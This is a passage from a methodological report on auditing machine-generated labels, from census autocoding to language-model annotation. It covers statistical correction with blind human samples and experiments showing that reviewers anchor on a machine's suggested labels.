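When software took over part of the coding, the offices audited it in much the same way. *Automated Coding Research at the Census Bureau*, by Gillman and Appel, describes how the US Census Bureau set the cutoff scores for its 1990 census software. Experts assigned "truth" codes to test cases, and for each category the Bureau chose the lowest score at which the software's codes matched the experts' often enough. Gillman and Appel warn that a mismatch with a truth code is not always an error, because the right code can be unclear.

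The Bureau tuned the census software to the error rate it expected from census clerks, and the software got 6.2% of its industry codes and 11.8% of its occupation codes wrong. For its regular surveys, the Bureau tuned the software to the error rate of its permanent coding staff instead. On test files, the software then got 6.3% of its occupation codes wrong, but it could code just 14% of the cases, compared with 37% in the census. The survey answers also differed from the census answers, so the stricter target may not explain the whole drop.

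The US Bureau of Labor Statistics compared software with people who already worked under staged review. Each year it collects about 300,000 short descriptions of injuries at work. Coders read a description, such as one of a nurse who strained her lower back catching a patient who slipped, and assign codes for the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event and the source. In an early test on 10,000 cases that people had already coded, the software agreed with the coders on the occupation in 80% of cases but on the event in only 49%, and nobody could tell how many of the differences were software errors.

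The Bureau then had a panel of experts recode 1,000 cases that the software had not trained on. The human codes had gone through a regional reviewer, a national reviewer and automatic consistency rules.

| Code | Software matched the experts | Reviewed human codes matched the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| Nature of injury | 88.2% | 82.0% |
| Part of body | 87.4% | 84.6% |
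| Event | 61.7% | 52.2% |
| Source | 65.8% | 62.7% |

The software did better on all five, though with 1,000 cases the small gaps for part of body and source could be due to chance. The human figures are poor for a process with two rounds of review. They show how accurate the finished codes were, not how many errors each reviewer caught, so the first coders may have done much worse. The test compared the software's unreviewed codes with human codes that had been reviewed, so it does not show how accurate the software's codes would be after the same review.

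Descriptions that lack detail probably cause part of the problem. *Note to Reviewer*, a document about the same survey, cites Measure's *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* for a human coding accuracy of 54% to 82%. It adds that the descriptions often lack the information coders need, so they have to phone the employer. An expert panel that reads the same few words can agree on the most plausible code without knowing what happened.

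### Audits of language-model labels

Papers from 2026 that audit language model labels use designs similar to those of the statistical offices. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations. Language models produced every label, such as whether an agency's response addresses a particular comment. To check the labels, one author reviewed ten from each of eleven steps while seeing the model's label, and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided.

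This is dependent verification, and the paper's appendix states that it is not a blind re-annotation. Because the checker saw the model's answer, the 95% is probably too high. The main text makes the check sound larger by describing 50 labels from each step. A sample of ten is very small. If a step gets 20% of its labels wrong, a sample of ten will contain no errors about one time in nine. The sample was also chosen to cover the different labels the model had given, so rare labels may affect the 95% more than their share of the dataset would justify.

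The project also ran two blind checks, with lower results. On 52 pairs of claims, the human and model labels matched 87% of the time. In the other check, an annotator judged whether a final regulation had taken its wording from a comment in 70 cases, and confirmed 80% of the positive labels. The tasks differ, so the gap between 95% and these figures does not measure the effect of seeing the label. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that randomises what reviewers see.

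The check on copied wording also included 19 cases, out of 70, that the model had not labelled as copied. The annotator found copied language in most of them. If the sample had contained only positive labels, nobody would have noticed that the model was missing cases.

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) presents a model that sorts documents into categories such as medical records, passwords and harmless files. The model scored 95.0% on the main test set and 93.8% on a smaller set from public sources. To audit the benchmark's labels, two reviewers relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing those labels or the model's. They agreed with each other on 197.

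The model and the benchmark disagreed on 25 of the 200 documents. After a second look, the reviewers decided the benchmark was wrong in 15 cases and the model in 10. The benchmark labels were therefore wrong for at least 7.5% of the sample, more than the model's 5% error rate on the main test set. Differences of a few points between models on this benchmark may reflect wrong labels as much as the models' mistakes.

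The paper's final figure is harder to interpret. After the corrections, and without five ambiguous documents, the model was right on 90.8% of the remaining 195, which leaves about 18 errors rather than 10. Some of the additional errors may be documents that both the model and the benchmark had mislabelled. Reviewers would have to relabel the whole sample, not just the disagreements, to find those.

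Blind relabelling cannot detect an error that the reviewers share. If both misunderstand what counts as a confidential document, they will agree on the wrong label. A sample of 200 also provides little information about rare categories. The scheme has 51 subcategories, so each would have about four documents on average.

Experts have less to review if they audit only the labels that differ from a model's predictions. Ihshaish, Mayhew and colleagues (2026), in *The record is part of the task*, trained models to read technicians' reports on aircraft display units and predict which part the workshop replaced. The labels came from the records of parts used. On a test set of 1,279 repairs, one model's predictions differed from the labels in 168 cases. Maintenance engineers at GE Aerospace reviewed those cases with the report, the label and the prediction in view. They judged that the report and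 the parts record contradicted each other in 126 cases, that the model had made a mistake in 35, and that the fault fell outside the available categories in 7.

These results do not show that 126 labels were wrong, because the parts record might be right and the technician's report incomplete. The engineers could also see the model's reading of the report, which may have biased them towards agreeing with it. Ihshaish and colleagues treat the audit as exploratory for these reasons.

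An audit that checks only disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it. The model matched the label on 1,111 of the 1,279 repairs, or 87%. Counting the 126 contradictions in its favour would raise this to 97%. But nobody checked the 1,111 matches. If the model and the label were both wrong in 5% of them, that would add about 56 errors, more than the 35 that the engineers found. The adjudicator in the death-certificate study also saw only disagreements, and she missed more than a quarter of the errors. Adding a random sample of the matches to the audit would give an estimate of how many errors it misses.

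### Correcting a statistic with a blind sample

An audit's error rate doesn't show how much the errors change a published figure, and sometimes they change it little. The 4.27% error rate that Harris and French found was for all the conditions on a certificate, but mortality tables use only the underlying cause of death. Many of the errors did not affect the underlying cause, which was wrong in only 2.21% of cases. When the causes were grouped into 281 broader categories, the error rate fell to 1.78%.

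Errors can also create a false pattern. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared labels from language models with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 often mistook direct address for hostility. It called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that the crowd considered harmless, the model flagged 12% of those without "you" and 51% of those that used the word four or more times. For a single crowd worker, the figures were 6% and 10%.

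Replies deep in a discussion address other people more often, so this bias changes the conclusion. According to Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply. According to the crowd's labels, it falls by 0.12 points. For a trend like this, Yue and Vance show that

machine trend = (*t* − *f*) × human trend + errors that follow the pattern being measured

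Here *t* is the share of toxic comments the model flags, and *f* is the share of harmless comments it flags. Errors spread evenly across the discussion only shrink the trend towards zero. For Haiku, *t* − *f* is about 0.46, so evenly spread errors alone would have shrunk the crowd's trend of −0.12 to about −0.06. The rest of Haiku's trend, almost a full point per level, comes from errors that become more common deeper in the discussion.

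A high agreement score does not guarantee an accurate trend. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as a perfect score. Yue and Vance calculated that a model with a kappa of 0.9 that flags as many comments as the crowd could still produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level. The usual correction for known error rates divides the machine trend by *t* − *f*. Here it makes the estimate worse, turning Haiku's trend of 0.93 into 2.02, because it enlarges the errors along with the trend.

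A better approach is to measure the machine's effect on the statistic itself. People label a random sample without seeing the machine's answers, and the analyst uses the differences to correct the result for the whole collection. For a simple share, the calculation is

corrected share = machine share in all items + (human share − machine share) in the sample

Suppose software gives 60% of 10,000 articles the heading Humans. People label 400 random articles. In 30 of them, the software assigned the heading and the people did not, and in 10, the people assigned it and the software did not. The software's count is 20 too high in 400 articles, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected share is 55%. The margin of error is about 3.1 points. With the 400 human labels alone, it would be about 4.9 points, and matching the combined estimate would take roughly 1,000 human labels. The machine labels therefore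 make the estimate more precise even though they are biased.

This is the basic idea of prediction-powered inference. A later version, PPI++, also estimates how informative the machine labels are and gives them less weight when they are poor. Design-based supervised learning (DSL) starts from a predicted label for each item. If a person has labelled the item, DSL adds the human label minus the prediction, divided by the item's chance of selection. In the example, each article had a 4% chance, so DSL multiplies each difference by 25. The analyst can then use the corrected values in a regression or another calculation. On average, the corrections remove the machine's bias however bad its labels are, provided that the selection probabilities are known and the human labels are right.

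The human labels have to be blind because the method treats them as the truth. If the people in the example had seen the software's labels and left half of its mistakes unchanged, the measured difference would have been 2.5 points and the corrected share 57.5%. The margin of error would also have shrunk to about 2.2 points because of the fewer disagreements. The resulting range, 55.3% to 59.7%, would look more precise but exclude the correct 55%.

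The number of human labels an audit needs depends on the statistic. Yue and Vance simulated audits on comments that already had human labels, revealing only some of those labels to each method. A 95% confidence interval should contain the right answer in 95% of audits, but for some combinations of model, dataset and statistic, PPI++ intervals contained it in only 55% of audits and DSL intervals in 79%.

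These methods sampled uniformly, which works badly when a few items have a large influence. One of the statistics relates a thread's share of toxic comments to its length. A single comment makes up half of a two-comment thread but only 0.5% of a 200-comment thread. A small uniform sample rarely includes comments from short threads, so the estimate may rest on very few of them.

Yue and Vance's own method, Threadsafe, gives priority to comments that could change the result most and whose labels are hardest to predict. It takes an initial sample, fits a model to those labels, and selects more comments in four rounds, refitting the model each time. Every comment still has a known chance of selection, so the method can weight the corrections properly. Its intervals were reliable with 250 or more labels. With 1,000 to 8,000 labels, they were about a quarter narrower than DSL's, and 1,000 labels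 were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend.

The figure of 1,000 depends on the size of the distortion. Haiku's trend was wrong by more than a point per level. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a distortion half as large would take about four times as many labels. Each human label in these audits is a majority vote, usually among four crowd workers, so 1,000 labels require around 4,000 individual judgments. An office that already has those judgments for other reasons could use them at no extra cost, but only if it had selected the items with known probabilities.

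Some statistics require a different kind of sample. For example, to measure how often toxic comments receive toxic replies, people have to label both the comments and their replies. A sample of unconnected comments cannot correct this rate, however large the sample is.

The correction also cannot be better than the human labels. When Yue and Vance counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters said so, toxic comments were 2.39 times as likely as others to receive a toxic reply. With only one rater per comment, the figure was 1.63, because random disagreement between raters hides part of the pattern. Raters' instructions and what they can see also affect the result. In a subset of comments, the figure was 2.48 with labels from raters who saw each reply alone and 3.36 with labels from a different group who also saw the comment being replied to.

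## Experiments on reviewers who see the machine's label first

The death-certificate audit counted the errors that dependent verifiers missed, but some certificates are hard to code whether or not the verifier sees an earlier code. To isolate the effect of a visible label, researchers can give two groups the same items, show the label to only one group and compare their answers. In a second design, rarely combined with the first, everyone sees a label, some labels are deliberately wrong, and researchers count how many people correct them, which gives the catch rate directly.

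### Early trials with grammatical tags

Linguists were among the first to try pre-annotation. The Penn Treebank is a collection of several million words of English in which every word carries a tag such as "plural noun". *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes a trial from the start of the project, in which four annotators with graduate training in linguistics tagged some texts by hand and corrected a program's tags on others. Tagging by hand took about twice as long as correcting, led to about twice as much disagreement between annotators, and had an error rate about 50% higher.

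A visible machine label can make people both faster and more accurate. Grammatical tagging suits this method because most words have an obvious tag. Hand taggers probably make many careless slips, while a program repeats the same few confusions, which a trained linguist can learn to watch for.

Beck and colleagues, however, cite a later study of grammatical tagging, Fort and Sagot's *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (2010), for the finding that errors left after pre-annotation are more systematic, while those of unaided annotators are more random. This matters when several people label each item and the majority decides. If three annotators each get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong at random, at least two of them are wrong on only 2.8% of items, so the vote removes most of the errors. If three reviewers all leave the same machine errors in place on 6% of items, the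 majority is wrong on more than twice as many items, even though each reviewer is more accurate than the hand annotators.

### Labelling themes in conversations

Deciding whether a speaker trusts a community organisation takes more judgement than deciding whether a word is a noun. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about Covid-19, vaccination and local support. Community workers had written a codebook for them with 20 labels under seven themes, such as "mistrust or skepticism" under vaccine hesitancy. A quotation could have several labels or none. A second set had 200 quotations from conversations in Boston and 41 labels.

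Five crowdworkers labelled each quotation, and each person worked in only one group. On the New York quotations there were five groups:

- a control group, which saw no suggestions;
- a group that saw GPT-4's labels listed under the quotation as suggested tags;
- a group that saw the same list, described as coming from AI;
- a group that found GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the answer options;
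- a group that saw a list from Llama 3.1, a model with downloadable weights.

On the Boston quotations, one group had no help and one saw GPT-4's list. Seven groups, 200 quotations and five people per quotation make 7,000 annotations, or 350 people doing 20 each. The published abstract gives the same numbers. The preprint gives 410 annotators and does not explain the difference, so 350 is the better figure for the experiment.

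Suggested labels did not save reviewers time. On the New York quotations, people took an average of 54 seconds per item without suggestions, 66 seconds with highlighted labels, 78 or 79 seconds with GPT-4's list and 91 seconds with Llama's. In Boston, the time rose from 72 seconds without suggestions to 84 seconds with them. The assisted groups also had to rate how helpful each set of suggestions was, which may account for some of the added time, but the figures give no sign that the suggestions would otherwise have saved much.

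In all the New York groups that saw suggestions, people reported more confidence and a better understanding of both the task and the community, but their understanding had not measurably improved. Schroeder and colleagues mixed in test questions on which earlier annotators had almost all agreed. People failed 11.6% of these questions, with no significant difference between groups.

A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they worked without help, and between 81% and 87% in the groups that saw those labels. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this increase. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

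A shift of this size can change an analyst's conclusions. Without help, people found four quotations that mentioned data as a reason for a decision about vaccination, which made data the rarest of the three personal motives in the codebook. After seeing GPT-4's list, they found 19, and data tied for second place with the wish to get back to normal.

These results do not show that the assisted labels were worse. The quotations had no expert gold labels, and agreement among the unaided crowdworkers was only low to moderate. With 20 possible labels per quotation, some people probably overlooked labels they would have accepted on a second look, and the suggestions may have reminded them. Anchoring would produce the same figures. The experiment would have needed suggestions known to be wrong to distinguish anchoring from helpful reminders.

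### Grading a model on labels it influenced

Whichever explanation is right, the assisted labels can't be used to measure how good the model is. Schroeder and colleagues scored the same GPT-4 output against two sets of human labels. Its average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 against the majority vote of people who had worked unaided, and 0.79 against the majority vote of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's average similarly rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference came from people who had seen Llama's list.

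The gain varied widely between labels:

| Label | GPT-4's F1 against unaided labels | GPT-4's F1 against labels it influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Health education and support | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Trust, rapport and relationships | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Mistrust or skepticism | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Unmet community needs | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Discussion of post-pandemic future | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The largest increase in agreement, 0.56, came on a label where the model and the unaided crowd had agreed very little. Low initial agreement can mean that the model applies the category differently from the people using it. Reviewers who accept its suggestions then apply the category the same way, which raises the agreement score and hides the difference. The pattern does not always hold, since agreement about unmet needs also started low but hardly rose.

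An organisation that uses such a score to decide how much a model may do without human review would get the wrong answer. The public-sector tool that Tan and colleagues describe lets a model score answers automatically if its macro-F1 is above 0.5. Under a similar rule, GPT-4 would have failed against Schroeder and colleagues' unaided labels and passed easily against the influenced ones, although they averaged a slightly different version of F1.

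Agreement between reviewers is misleading in the same way, because they have all seen the same suggestion. *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) had annotators check passages and labels that a language model had marked in advance. The paper treats full agreement among three annotators as confirmation that a label is reliable, and it reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 between the human majority and the model's overall labels. That figure partly reflects the model's agreement with itself, because the annotators had already seen its work and, when no two of them agreed, the paper used one of the model's own predictions, chosen at random, as the human label.

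### Trained analysts and their topics

Specialists might be less swayed by the machine's label than crowdworkers, who have little stake in a codebook they first read a few minutes earlier. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four experts in international policy on transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts first drew up a list of topics. Two of them worked alone and found 14 and 21 topics, which they merged into 27. The other two started with a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, found 14 and 12, and settled on 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics and seldom added their own. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which had no counterpart in the model's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts defended firmly although it took up a small part of the transcripts. If everyone had started from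 the model's list, they might have left this topic out, and nobody checking labels against that list would have noticed.

In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new transcripts, one with the model's assignments in view and one without. Each transcript was labeled both ways, by different experts. Agreement with the model, measured by kappa, averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It rose on all four transcripts, by 0.09 to 0.48. The model's precision against the experts' labels rose from 44% to 71%, and its recall from 58% to 80%. Schroeder and colleagues found the same inflation.

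The experts also worked much faster, at 225 words a minute against 96. The faster rate is close to adults' silent reading speed, which leaves little time to weigh 20 topics per paragraph. The figure comes from only three experts, and they differed widely. Interruptions spoiled the fourth expert's timings.

A follow-up did not find the same gain in speed. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, asked six analysts to assign topics to plans written by school principals in Missouri. The analysts read 71 words a minute with the model's suggestions and 74 without them. Their agreement with the model still rose from 55% to 73% when they saw suggestions, and was 71% when the instructions also warned them about anchoring. Analysts can therefore drift towards the model's labels without working faster, so measuring their speed will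 not detect the drift.

In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators label social media comments about housing by hand, recording how worried the writer was and what the writer blamed for high prices or thought would lower them. The same annotators then corrected labels from a language model. They agreed with one another much more in this second round, and both the mix of labels and the combinations in which labels occurred changed significantly. The model's own labels showed no similar shift, which suggests that the comments in the two rounds did not differ in character. Since the unaided round came first, practice may explain some of the extra agreement.

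In experiments where people answer alone before seeing the machine's suggestion, a second reading can itself change their minds. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of news classification, showed participants a model's label together with its explanation. By its own account, the study needed further control groups to separate the effects of the label, the explanation and the rereading.

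### Planted errors in emissions figures

Beck and colleagues planted errors, so they could count how many the reviewers missed. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value for one type of emissions in one year, which the researchers had written themselves but presented as the AI's. The crowdworkers were asked whether the value was correct. The researchers took the right answers from an earlier project in which experts had labelled the tables.

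The experiment varied three things, and the combinations gave eight groups:

- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- People who called a value wrong either had to type the correct one or could simply move on.
- Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, of which four had wrong values and three had right ones.

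The share of errors people caught depended mainly on the kind of error. They caught 82% of values with mistyped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell, such as a figure for the wrong year. They caught 31% of values that came from the right place but broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. These rules, which appeared at the bottom of every screen, required, for example, that a value cover the whole company.

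Participants made the opposite mistake with one table, where only 21% accepted a correct value for BlackBerry. Recognizing that it was correct required knowledge of two ways to account for purchased electricity. People who lacked the knowledge to judge therefore did not always defer to the machine, and in this case they overcorrected heavily.

Neither the opening values nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. People who had just seen three wrong values checked the next seven about as well as people who had seen three right ones. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely to matter, or people may already have been trying and found the task hard. Participants spent 54 seconds on tables with wrong values and 55 on tables with right ones, so the time someone spends on an item is a poor guide to whether they have found anything.

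Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, some participants answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also overcorrected more. The people who had not taken the survey, more than half of the sample, performed much like the respondents who were more enthusiastic about AI. Attitudes cannot be randomly assigned, so something that goes along with scepticism, such as a habit of careful reading, could be the real cause.

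Reviewers who had to type a corrected value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong values, a result highlighted in the abstracts of both the preprint and the 2026 journal version. The preprint's results section adds that these reviewers were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for age, attitudes and other factors.

Both descriptions can be true, because people who had to type a value also overcorrected less. Suppose the extra work lowers the share of wrong values caught from 65% to 62% and the share of right values spoiled from 32% to 24%. These rates are invented, but on four wrong values and three right ones they give accuracies of 66% and 68%, as in the experiment. Which effect matters more depends on how often the machine is wrong. More than half of the scored values in the experiment were wrong, whereas a usable labelling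 system might be wrong on 10% of items. At the same rates, requiring people to type a value for 10,000 such items would leave 30 more machine errors in place but prevent 720 correct values from being spoiled. An office that mainly wants accurate files might welcome the extra work, but one that uses review to find rare, serious mistakes should not.

The experiment had no group that read the tables without a machine value, so it cannot show how much the suggestions helped or harmed. Some of the errors that people missed would have been hard to avoid in any case.

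### Why the kind of task matters

An objective task has one right answer, settled by the rules and the source, while a subjective task has several that competent people can defend. Checking a machine-labelled figure against a table is easier than finding the figure, because the reviewer can use the label to see where to look, and a mistyped digit is obvious when the two numbers are side by side. A theme assigned to a quotation can't be checked this way, so the reviewer judges whether it is reasonable, and several different themes usually are.

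The emissions experiment shows that objective tasks vary too. A value that breaks a rule still matches the number in the table, so a reviewer who checks only for a match will approve it. To catch it, the reviewer has to apply the rule from the beginning, which is most of the work the suggestion was supposed to save.

Tasks can also be objective for some items and subjective for others. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the coding behind several published political science studies and sorted the texts by how much language models disagreed about them. Subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Texts of the second kind often have no settled answer, so a reviewer's change towards the model's label cannot simply be counted as an error. However, the analyst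 loses information about how much people differ on these texts, because reviewed labels can look unanimous when the same people working alone would have split.

### Clinicians with wrong suggestions

Some of the clearest evidence on experts comes from medicine. Radiologists sort mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale from a normal result to known cancer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned categories with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were correct for all ten practice images and wrong for 12 of the 40 that followed.

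In the table, the first column of percentages is the catch rate, and the second is 100% minus the spoil rate. The last column applies the break-even formula, *s* / (*c* + *s*).

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right when the suggestion was right | Machine error rate above which their review helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 19.8% | 79.7% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 24.8% | 81.3% | 43% |
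| Very experienced (5) | 45.5% | 82.3% | 28% |

The suggestions were wrong on 30% of the test images. At that rate, the inexperienced radiologists' final categories were wrong about 38% of the time, which is worse than the simulated machine alone. The very experienced group was wrong about 29% of the time, roughly the same as the machine. Very experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but were about as likely to choose a wrong category when the suggestion was right. Some of these errors may come from the scale, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse and the gold label for a borderline image is debatable. The experiment compared right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how the same radiologists would have done alone.

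In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases, with and without model predictions. Without predictions, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised this by about 3 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11 points. Clinicians therefore lost more from bad suggestions than they gained from good ones, though the size of each effect depends on how good and how bad the two models were.

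Suggestions from a chatbot have a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against about 85% for the others. All 44 had completed a course on using AI.

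### Teams compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually beat people alone, but on average it did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as staged review does. Tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, showed gains.

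The outcome also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI did, adding people tended to lower its accuracy. People seem to be better at judging when to overrule a weaker system than a stronger one. This fits the theory of deferral, because as the machine improves, the items on which the reviewer is more likely than the machine to be right become rarer and harder to recognise.

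The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and models have become much stronger since. AI alone now does better than humans alone on more tasks, so the average result for teams might be worse if someone repeated the analysis today. But the better of the two partners is a demanding standard, because an organisation often cannot tell in advance which partner is better. A team that does slightly worse may still be a reasonable choice when the alternative is to guess between them.

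### What crowdworkers can show about trained analysts

Schroeder and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both caution that specialists may behave differently from crowdworkers. The studies of analysts allow a rough comparison. The useful figure is the share of suggestions that people accept with help among those they would have left out without it:

share taken up = (acceptance with help − acceptance alone) / (1 − acceptance alone)

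Here acceptance is the share of the model's labels that people also assign, and the formula assumes that nobody who sees a label drops it if they would have assigned it on their own. In New York, acceptance of GPT-4's suggestions rose from 40% to 81–87% when crowdworkers saw them, so they took up 68–78% of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out. Acceptance rose from 44% to 71% in the policy study and from 68% to 84% in the school study, so the analysts in both took up about half of such suggestions.

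Most of this gap may come from how the crowdworkers' labels were counted. Their figures describe majorities of five, which exaggerate shifts in individual behaviour. If each person chooses a typical suggested label 45% of the time unaided and 70% of the time with the model's help, a majority of five will choose it 41% and 84% of the time. Those figures are close to the ones in the experiment, but each individual has taken up only 45% of the suggestions they would otherwise have left out, slightly less than the analysts did. This calculation is rough because real suggestions vary in plausibility, but it gives no reason to think that the policy experts and school analysts resisted the model better than the crowdworkers did.

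Other differences between crowdworkers and professional reviewers remain untested. Crowdworkers typically see a codebook once, for half an hour, and never hear which of their decisions were wrong. Library indexers and coders in statistical offices apply the same rules for years and may learn where the software tends to fail. They would probably catch more of the rule-based errors that 69% of the participants in the emissions task failed to catch. The results from the very experienced radiologists point in that direction, but there were only five of them, and they still missed more than half of the wrong suggestions.

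But reviewers may also do worse in ordinary work than in these experiments. The emissions task had only ten tables, too few to show much fatigue, and the policy experts were explaining their reasoning aloud in front of note-takers. A clerk who checks 500 labels a day, alone and against a target, has less reason to stop and think. Harris and French suspected that their verifiers did better in the study than they would have done in production, and the same may be true here. An office would have to plant known errors in its own queue to measure what share its staff catch.

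## Experiments on changing the review step

Because reviewers leave so many wrong machine labels in place, researchers and companies have tried changing what reviewers see, what they have to do and which items they review. A change is worthwhile only if the extra errors reviewers catch outweigh the correct labels they make wrong and the time the change adds, but few experiments measure all three.

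### Judging first and seeing the label afterwards

The most direct protection against anchoring is to show reviewers the machine label only after they have chosen their own. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a process at Duolingo. One trained annotator for each of 11 languages read short texts and labelled what each one revealed about its speaker, such as whether the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. The annotators labelled every text without seeing the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected texts on which the annotator and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

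The model's labels can still help at that point, because people overlook things. The company's older annotations had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes when measured against the final labels, but their recall was often around 0.5. Recall was low partly because Gao and colleagues chose about two texts on which the model and the older labels disagreed for every one on which they agreed, and because they had rewritten the guidelines. They recommend that reviewers judge each text before seeing the model's label, because of the anchoring that Choi and Schroeder and their colleagues found, but they did not compare this with showing the label from the start.

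Buçinca and colleagues did make that comparison, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at a photo of a meal and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The analysis covers 199 crowdworkers. Some saw no suggestion, and some saw a suggestion with an explanation straight away. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, an approach known as cognitive forcing:

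- they answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button;
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

The table gives the share of answers that named the right ingredient. The middle column is calculated from the other two, given that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

| Design | All items | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
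|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 42% | 40% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 72% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 67% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the suggestion was wrong, but people who saw no suggestion did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people seem to have followed fewer of the right suggestions too. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

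These figures imply that the best design depends on how reliable the label is. If the same rates held for every item, people would do best with no suggestion when the label had less than about a 45% chance of being right, with cognitive forcing between about 45% and 79%, and with an immediate suggestion above that. The 79% threshold depends on a five-point difference that could be due to chance, and both thresholds would differ for another task. Still, triage sends reviewers the items with the least reliable labels, where an immediate suggestion does the most harm.

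Participants' opinions were a poor guide to which design worked. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong.

Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs worked especially badly for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a milder design that gave people only part of the explanation. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions in experiments on finding the shortest path through a network (264 people) and correcting spelling and grammar (210 people).

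Having reviewers judge before they see the model's label can take longer. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, then did the same kind of labelling without the model's answers. The second round took about 50% longer, and agreement fell only slightly. Two people are too few for a reliable estimate, and in Schroeder's experiment suggestions saved no time. If the 50% increase held for a team that checks 2,000 labels a day at a minute each, the team would need about two more people.

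Hiding the label also can't prevent errors that people would make anyway. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, software suggested a diagnosis during some consultations and ran unseen in the background of others. When its diagnosis was wrong, doctors who saw it gave a matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who did not see it. The difference could be due to chance. Even if it is real, about 70% of the matching errors would have occurred without the suggestion. *AISIM* found a clearer effect among general practitioners and radiologists. When the software's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that the doctors agreed with them were about 3.8 times as high if the suggestions were visible (plausible range 1.6 to 8.8).

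### Choosing from the full list

With an approve button, agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes several, so a tired reviewer has a reason to agree. The full list in Tan and colleagues' tool makes both about equally easy, though the machine's label stays on the screen and can still bias the reviewer toward it.

The tool's pilot also had no comparison group and was very small. Participants reviewed about 40 outputs in total, so if the model had been wrong on 10% of them, there would have been only four errors to catch. Five of the six people who answered the questionnaire said the tool made their evaluations more efficient, but they were rating the whole tool, which also writes test questions and runs them.

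The nearest controlled evidence is Beck and colleagues' finding that people corrected fewer values when each correction required typing. The typing added work only when people disagreed with a value. This suggests that the relative effort of accepting and correcting a value matters, which is the idea behind the list, but nobody in that experiment used a list.

### Finding the doubtful labels

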